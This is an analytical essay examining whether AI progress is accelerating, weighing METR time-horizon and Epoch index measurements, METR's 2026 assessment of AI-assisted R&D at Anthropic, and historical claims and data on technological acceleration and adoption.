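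GPT-5, released in August 2025, brought the next slump. Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and The New Yorker ran an essay by Cal Newport asking what would happen if AI never got much better. The disappointment was fair given what OpenAI had led people to expect, but GPT-5 was ahead of the trend. METR estimated its time horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, up from about 55 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February. At the trend rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about an hour and a half by August.

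Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* cites a study in which leading models tried to reproduce known software vulnerabilities by writing a working attack in a single attempt. Their success rate rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025.

The mood changed again after a group of models released in November and December 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, made coding agents much more dependable. (A coding agent writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision.) In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said that it would take about a decade before agents worked as well as an employee or an intern. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since.

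METR's measurements show no change as abrupt as that. Opus 4.5, released three and a half months after GPT-5, had a time horizon of nearly five hours, about twice GPT-5's. That is somewhat faster than the rate of growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, but the margins of error were so wide that the two rates may have been the same. By this measure, progress was about as fast when commentators were disappointed as when they were amazed.

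Karpathy could still be right about his own work. An agent that gets most of the way through a task and then breaks something may take more time than it saves, while a slightly better one finishes the job. Steady improvement can move a tool past that point in a few weeks, which feels sudden to the person using it. It is a mistake to infer from a sudden change in usefulness that the growth rate has changed, or from the quiet months before it that progress had stalled.

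Panels surveyed on a fixed schedule give a steadier record than essays and posts. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey wave from November and December 2025, AI had beaten most panellists' near-term expectations on benchmarks. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer. Over much the same period, the American public soured on AI. The comparison with the previous summer spans nine months, so it doesn't show whether the panel shared the gloom of August in between.

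### Who notices progress

Many people who think AI is moving too fast hardly use chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, while 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. At least 39% of all adults therefore held that view without using a chatbot every day, and at least 14% held it without using one at all. Their impression of speed must come largely from news, conversation, work and AI built into other products.

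Casual users have direct experience of chatbots, but it may not help them much in judging how fast AI is improving. The most common use in Pew's survey was searching for information, at 42% of adults, and 25% used chatbots for fun. A model from 2024 could already suggest a recipe or summarise an article well enough for most purposes, so, as with a saturated benchmark, a much stronger model may give an answer that seems no better.

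Heavy users bring harder problems, so they have more room to see improvement, but they can also miss it. A programmer who gives an agent ten-minute tasks one year and day-long tasks the next may see it fail about as often in both years and conclude that little has changed. The agent is now failing at much harder tasks, but only someone who kept a record or went back to an old model would see how much it had improved.

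GPT-5 was an unusual test of this. Many heavy users had already used o3 and similar reasoning models for months, so GPT-5 was an incremental improvement for them. The commentators who found it underwhelming were comparing it with these earlier models, which most ChatGPT users had barely used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly after the release that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the standard paid plan from 7% to 24%.

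Beliefs about AI's current ability also vary with age. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 43% of Americans said that AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. Among adults under 45, 48% said it was the same or better, compared with 31% of older adults. The younger group was also somewhat more likely to say that AI was moving at the right pace. The group that rated AI's abilities higher was therefore not the one more likely to call its pace too fast, which suggests that "too fast" is not mainly a judgment about how much AI can do.

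## Historical data on earlier claims of acceleration

Disputes about AI's future often rest on disagreements about the history of technology, as Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). People who believe technology has always sped up expect AI to continue the pattern, while those who believe progress runs into limits expect AI to level off. For more than a century, writers have claimed that technological change is accelerating, so there is now enough data to check some of their claims.

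### What Adams, Toffler, Kurzweil and Rosa claimed

The American historian Henry Adams's *A Law of Acceleration* (1904) was an early attempt to measure the pace of progress. Adams estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of this growth came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power out of each ton. On these figures, coal tonnage doubled only every 14 or 15 years.

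A constant doubling time means a steady growth rate, so the acceleration in Adams's law comes from earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, and wrote that the choice "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He gave a series for the horsepower of ocean steamers, but only its last value, 30,000 in 1905, was observed. He calculated the rest by halving that number for each earlier decade, so the series can't be used to test the rule.

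In a 1909 essay, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Henry Adams supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, ending in 1900, would be followed by an electric phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about four, so human thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025. The results depend on the unit of time. If the 300 years are counted as 3,600 months, the square root is 60 months, and the electric phase lasts five years instead of 17.

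Coal power did not keep doubling every ten years. Ten more doublings would have multiplied it about a thousandfold by 2000, but world coal output grew only about sixfold over the century, and better engines could not have made up the difference. Adams did identify the opposite mistake, though. Scientists around 1850 had assumed that such growth could not last, and he complained that this belief survived into the 1880s.

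Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) was mainly about how people cope with change. The title is his term for the stress of too much change in too short a time. To show how recent most technology is, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes. People spent about 650 of these in caves, and had printing for only the last six and electric motors for only the last two.

Toffler also cited a study in which household appliances introduced in the US before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959 took eight. But his book was published in 1970, too early for an appliance launched in 1950 to have shown a 34-year climb. Some of the newer products may not have peaked yet, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

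The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. On this view, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The essay gives no unit for progress in general, and the arithmetic is also off. If the rate doubles smoothly every ten years, the total over a century is

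(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1)

or about 15,000 years. Kurzweil seems to have counted each decade at the speed it reaches only at its end.

Kurzweil's data on computing are much better. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966, and then to about one year by 2000, which is acceleration in the strict sense. Kurzweil attributed it to feedback, in which better computers help engineers design the next ones and people spend more on computing as it improves. Any single technology, such as vacuum tubes, follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new one then takes over.

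The sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes three kinds of acceleration in *Social Acceleration* (2005). Technology gets faster, social arrangements such as jobs and families change more often, and people fit more activities into a day. Rosa drew on other researchers' findings and did not build a long-run data series of his own. He concedes that sociologists have no agreed way to measure the rate of social change. His most useful point for AI is that faster tools give people more free time unless they take on enough extra work to use up the time saved. Someone who writes five times as many emails as they once wrote letters will feel more rushed, even though each email takes less time. People may therefore feel growing time pressure even when their tools improve at a constant rate.

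### How long countries wait for new technologies

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Use of a technology grows steeply just after it arrives and more slowly later, so a country where use is still growing steeply probably adopted it late. They date the invention of steam and motor ships to 1788 and, from this pattern, estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

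The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 47 years in the 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper and 45 in the published version (2010). It was 42 years in Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2018), which covered 25 technologies. Lags have shortened a great deal. In the 2008 version, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average.

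The spread of technology has accelerated, but the acceleration is not recent. Comin and Hobijn found that the trend had almost the same slope before and after 1950, so it started long before digital technology. They add that it cannot continue forever. At 4.3 years per decade, a 15-year adoption lag would disappear in about 35 years.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. The average lag was 41 years. The table gives some of the paper's estimates.

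| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies generally arrived sooner after their invention, but solar power took longer than the telegraph. The lag also depends on the invention date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were already on the roads in the 1890s. Counting from then would raise the car's lag to well over a century.

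Much of the decline in adoption lags comes from poorer countries. Over a century of inventions, lags fell by about 70% in developing economies and by about half in advanced ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) likewise found that countries' use of technologies converged three times as fast for those developed since 1925 as for older ones. The fall in the world average therefore overstates how much adoption has sped up in the countries where new technologies usually start.

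Fink and colleagues also report a sharp recent acceleration. Each later year of invention shortened the lag by 0.9% for technologies invented before 1990 and by 5.7% for those invented after 1990. But the 5.7% figure relies on only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. In their model, Comin and Hobijn distinguish a radically new technology from a new version of an old one, such as an improved tractor, and 4G looks more like the latter.

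The data also end in 2023, so no country could show a 4G lag of more than 14 years, and any country still without 4G by then is left out. The appliance data in Toffler's book have the same problem. Finally, the mobile figures include people who are within reach of a network but don't use it. The post-1990 estimate is therefore weak evidence that adoption has recently sped up.

### Household adoption in the United States

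Popular articles often illustrate acceleration with charts of what American households own. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) lists how long products took to spread from about 10% to 90% of households: 74 years for the car, 66 for the telephone, 54 for the stove and 19 for colour television.

The list leaves out black-and-white television, which went from 9% of households in 1950 to 87% in 1960, according to Nielsen. Radio also spread quickly. According to The Pietist Schoolman's *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), half of households had a radio by 1931, 11 years after commercial broadcasting began. The telephone, invented in 1876, did not reach half of households until 1946. Cars passed the halfway mark in 1925, fell back during the Depression and the war, and passed it again in 1947, so slow adoption can reflect a bad economy as much as the technology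 itself.

The data behind such charts are also uneven. Our World in Data's *Technology adoption by households in the United States* (2026) combines census figures, academic papers, audience research and commercial surveys. Tech Brew compares these household figures with smartphone ownership among adults in cities and suburbs, which is a different population.

Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, made a more careful comparison, using 31 electrical products sold in the US between 1923 and 1996. For each product, he estimated the highest share of households that would ever own it and how long ownership took to rise from 10% to 90% of that share. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took 13.8 years to make that rise, and one that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years, so diffusion speed grew by about 2% a year.

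Households adopted products faster, but mainly because they had more money and the products were of different kinds. Rising incomes, unemployment, demographic change and the mix of products explained almost all of the differences in speed, and no trend remained after Van den Bulte allowed for them.

A similar caution applies to ChatGPT, which drew about 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023, according to Fink and colleagues. It reached people through phones and internet connections they already had. Its extraordinarily fast spread does not measure how fast AI models were improving.

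### Costs and computing power

Time series of cost and performance are a closer measure of technical progress. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), the physicist Doyne Farmer, Béla Nagy and colleagues collected data on 62 technologies, from chemicals to electronics. They fitted several formulas to the early part of each series and checked how well each predicted the rest.

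Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. Most of the technologies studied therefore improved at a fairly steady rate, though that rate differed greatly between technologies. Long records exist mainly for products that succeeded, so the sample probably overstates how fast technology in general improves.

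Computing is the strongest evidence for Kurzweil's claim. *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy et al., 2011) examined six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information. It rejected constant exponential growth in all six and found that shrinking doubling times fitted the data. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found much faster growth after the 1940s than before, but attributed it to one major break around the Second World War. If he is right, growth in computing sped up once, when electronics arrived, rather than continuously.

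Kurzweil's one-year doubling time didn't last. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) studied 470 graphics chips (the type of processor used for most AI) released between 2006 and 2021. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, which gives about 64-fold growth over those 15 years. A forecaster in 2001 who extended the one-year doubling time would have expected more than 30,000-fold growth over the same period. One who assumed the doubling time would keep shrinking would have overestimated by even more.

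### Productivity and the cost of new ideas

US workers' output per hour grew by about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014, according to the economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). If technology had transformed the economy ever faster, the growth rate should have kept rising. Gordon argues that electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed life more than computers have.

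Critics reply that official statistics miss free digital services and improvements in quality. Gordon answers that the statistics missed even more of the earlier gains, such as the benefits of clean water. A more serious limitation for AI is that productivity responds late to new technology. Firms had used computers for decades before US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and growth slowed again about ten years later. Gordon's series is good evidence against a general law of acceleration, but it can't show whether a new technology is improving quickly.

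In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double in that time to maintain the same growth rate.

The density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini cite these findings as a sign that technological development may be slowing. However, progress can stay steady while the return per researcher falls, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough, as it did for chips.

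### How a list of milestones can create acceleration

Many claims of acceleration rely on lists of important inventions, whose dates cluster towards the present. Some of this clustering occurs because recent inventions are better remembered and documented. A historian of the Middle Ages may list one invention per century, while a journalist can name ten AI models from the past year, few of which will still be on such lists in 2100.

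If important inventions arrive at a constant rate, but the chance that one appears on a list of them is inversely proportional to its age, the list will contain as many inventions from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago. If the typical gap between listed inventions is 250 years among those from 1,000 years ago, it will be five years among those from 20 years ago. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the gaps fall along a straight line towards the present, which looks like a law of acceleration.

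The same line would appear whenever someone drew up the list. A list from 1900, for example, would show inventions crowding towards 1900. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection to Kurzweil's charts. To distinguish real acceleration from fading memory, a researcher could compare lists made at different dates, or count only inventions old enough for their importance to be clear.

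Even with perfect records, the choice of what to include can also make change appear to accelerate. In his account of human lifetimes, Toffler treats tens of thousands of years in caves as one stage, then counts writing, printing and the electric motor separately. Someone who listed each improvement in stone tools would get a flatter chart. Kurzweil's computing series relies on 49 "famous" machines, though their speeds and prices can at least be measured. The World Economic Forum (2018) illustrated the speed of modern adoption with a chart from which many older technologies had been removed.

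Other choices of data and measure can show a slowdown. Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, took more than 7,000 innovations from a reference book and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. That result is no more reliable than Kurzweil's, because a reference book may leave out recent innovations whose importance isn't yet clear, and because there is no obvious reason for innovations to grow in proportion to population.

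For AI, this means a timeline of model releases or famous results is poor evidence of acceleration. Companies now release more models and publicise them more heavily, so recent years would have more entries even if the rate of progress had stayed the same.

### Whether AI is different

A technology can help improve itself without making progress accelerate. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, yet chip research needed more and more people. Kurzweil had already argued that computers can contribute to their own development, which is also the usual reason given for treating AI differently from coal and telephones.

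What matters is whether the help grows faster than the work gets harder. In Bloom and colleagues' model, a technology at level *A*, with research effort *R*, grows at a rate proportional to

R / A^β

where β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by about 35%, which makes β roughly 0.2. Each doubling of density thus raised the research needed for the next one by about 15%. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that the effort it supplies grows in proportion to *A*^λ. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

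These cases correspond to three possible futures that Fisher and Severini describe, in which innovations outpace bottlenecks, keep level with them or fall behind. They think science cannot prove which future to expect, whether a machine can be intelligent or how far ahead anyone can usefully predict. That seems right for the distant future. Kurzweil and his critic Theodore Modis used similar data and still disagreed, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but it has since passed 90% in the US.

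Over shorter periods, however, evidence can narrow the dispute. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that in tasks without good information on the desired outcome, AI learns mostly from how humans act, so it will not outperform them and is unlikely to reveal new insights. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can go beyond human work where success is easy to check, but they don't test Acemoglu's argument, because a proof is either valid or not. The argument about bottlenecks also remains open, because a system that proves theorems may still have to wait for computing power or slow experiments.

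To support the claim that AI is different, researchers would need to show that it increases the output of finished research, such as better models from the same computing power. Evidence of faster coding would not be enough. Nor would researchers' impressions, since the developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Researchers would also have to separate AI's contribution from the effect of spending, which has grown enormously. Under Wright's law, a boom in production speeds up progress even when a technology does not help improve itself.

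A lasting feedback loop would also require AI's effect on researchers' output to keep growing over several generations of models. If AI doubles their output once and the gain then stays constant, progress may speed up for a while, but rising difficulty will slow it again. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed is relevant only to that initial gain.

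## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

The two most widely used measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, have both risen faster since about 2024 than before. Both rely mostly on tasks that a computer can grade. In 2026, OpenAI and Google began publishing figures on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's work. AI does much worse on that work than on the computer-graded tasks.

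### How METR works out a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, and paid them extra for speed or success. It excluded attempts in which people gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, then took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. A task that took one person an hour and another four hours therefore counts as a two-hour task.

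METR combined three benchmarks because no single one is easy enough for a model from 2019 and hard enough for one from 2025. The first consists of 66 software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, contains longer programming tasks. The third, RE-Bench, contains machine-learning research problems, and Second Thoughts explains that most experts can make progress on them in eight hours. METR puts all the tasks on one scale by how long they take people.

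METR then ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an employer who needs the work to be right four times out of five, the 80% horizon is the relevant one, and it equals *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

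Finally, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about 55 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled between ten and eleven times in six years, or roughly once every seven months.

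### Doubling times from March 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, it added 73 tasks to its test set, removed 15, and corrected others that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the task lengths for 14 models on the new set and compared the new trend with the old one.

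| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in parentheses are confidence intervals. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the top row uses their original estimates in both columns.

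When METR changed its tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from a little over two hours to more than three and a half, so the trend line started lower and ended higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Part of the difference between the seven-month doubling time from March 2025 and the 131-day one from January 2026 comes from the change in tasks, not from faster progress.

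But the new tasks don't explain all of it. On both sets, later starting dates give shorter doubling times, as they would if progress were accelerating.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used longer and harder tasks and estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A year at that rate contains about 3.3 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about ten. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the same growth takes about 23 months.

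The successive estimates of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months don't show that growth sped up during 2026. The November estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR had already estimated in January for models released since 2024.

The trend of AI time horizons doubling every seven months is out of date. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about seven hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach up to 27 hours. Based on these two endpoints alone, the doubling time is a little over four months, though the tasks used for the measurements changed in between.

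### Why a trend can be firmer than its latest point

A single model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. In early January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's creators, put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's revision raised it to 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to about 12. On the original tasks, the upper end of the interval was 21 hours.

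The intervals are wide because the best models fail only a few tasks, and those failures determine the estimate. Lee reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans 3.7 doublings. That is more than a year of progress even at the November rate, so the estimate can't show whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

Longer tasks reduce the problem, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the rest, so the lengths of the tasks used to compare the best models are uncertain.

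*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how much these human times affect METR's results. METR treats the times as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

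Horizons can change this much without affecting the doubling time because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. This could have happened if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but could not test with the available data. These people's times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and the true growth faster than METR's estimate.

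### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times. It starts with many models' scores on many benchmarks, and assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores at once. The oldest models have no scores on the newest benchmarks, but models in between have scores on both old and new ones, which show how much harder the new ones are. The unit is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

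The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until spring 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, among the models METR has tested. By that rule, 8 points a year means the time horizon doubles every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means it doubles every four months.

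Those figures are close to METR's older and newer estimates, which is some evidence that the speedup does not come from METR's choice of tasks. This comparison is only partly independent, because the conversion rate comes from METR's models and both measures rely heavily on programming.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, including the ECI, all of which focus on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models for those fields because a program can check the answer and reward the model automatically. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools, which recent training has not concentrated on. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could have missed a real change. Epoch warns that progress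 may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal test scores, computing budgets and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

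METR's main published measurement compares how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Anthropic had published its own estimate in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its Haiku 5.5 model.

| Estimate | Recent speed as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
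| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |

METR's figure is higher than the system card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

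The figure for all developers is a reason for caution because it suggests a much smaller speedup across the industry. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while without speeding up progress at the frontier. METR also accepts that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

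### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model. Compute was still growing, but no faster than before. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these factors could explain why it lasted.

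METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate at which Anthropic improves its models rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without that use of AI. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speedup. These findings could overlap, since spending on running AI agents is also an input.

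Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

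That second effect can be large. If AI does 55% of a project's work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish could easily make up the other 45%. So the polls could be roughly accurate about some kinds of work and still fit METR's estimate for the company.

In May, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small, the questions were badly framed, and METR's own earlier research had shown how unreliable such self-reports can be.

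Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reports, but they overstate the gain in output if coding agents write longer code for the same job. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line is as useful and as concise as before. This is Kwa's personal opinion, and some colleagues reject it.

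### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential before publication. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defended the removals, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

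Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and there are some reasons to do so. METR disclosed that evidence had been redacted and described what kinds were missing. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not confirming what they already believed. METR also criticised its host, Anthropic, judging that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration under way at the time.

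But readers who trust METR's honesty may still interpret the evidence differently. METR says that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders can't test whether a different interpretation would change the 80% figure. The estimate of a doubling is easier to assess because METR published its range under other analysis choices, and the bottom of that range is close to no acceleration.

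### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

All these comparisons of speed assume that equal steps on a scale represent equal improvements. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but while one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, five extra points on a benchmark could be a minor improvement or a huge one. For example, on a test of making scientific breakthroughs, the first few successes would change the world, and raising the success rate afterwards would matter less.

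Time horizons look better in this respect because hours are a fixed unit, but the ability needed for each doubling could still vary. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might take more. Suppose that ability grows at a constant rate and that each doubling needs 10% less additional ability than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, the tenth takes less than three, so the time horizon grows faster and faster without any acceleration in the underlying ability.

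The objection also applies to the ECI. Its steps are equal only because Epoch's formula defines them that way, and another formula that fitted the scores about as well could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

Lewis's argument works well against claims about capability in general, but less well against claims about a particular quantity. METR's statement that Anthropic made two years of progress in one refers to two years' worth of index points, which doesn't imply twice as much useful ability. But the time horizon on METR's tasks either doubles every 3.6 months now or it doesn't, whatever scale "true" capability has. A company that wants to know when agents will handle week-long programming jobs needs to know how fast that time horizon is doubling, and it can find this out without a general scale of capability.

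### Tasks that need judgement

Another objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges. A program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes or limit resources. Witkin also criticises METR for timing a very small sample of people, mostly from its own network, and concludes that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

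METR included some less well-defined tasks in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks need the kind of judgement a researcher uses to choose what to work on, and no program can score them to provide the reward signal that has made models so good at coding.

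Models are also improving at work that requires judgement. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. There is no good evidence on whether models' judgement has improved at a steady or increasing rate.

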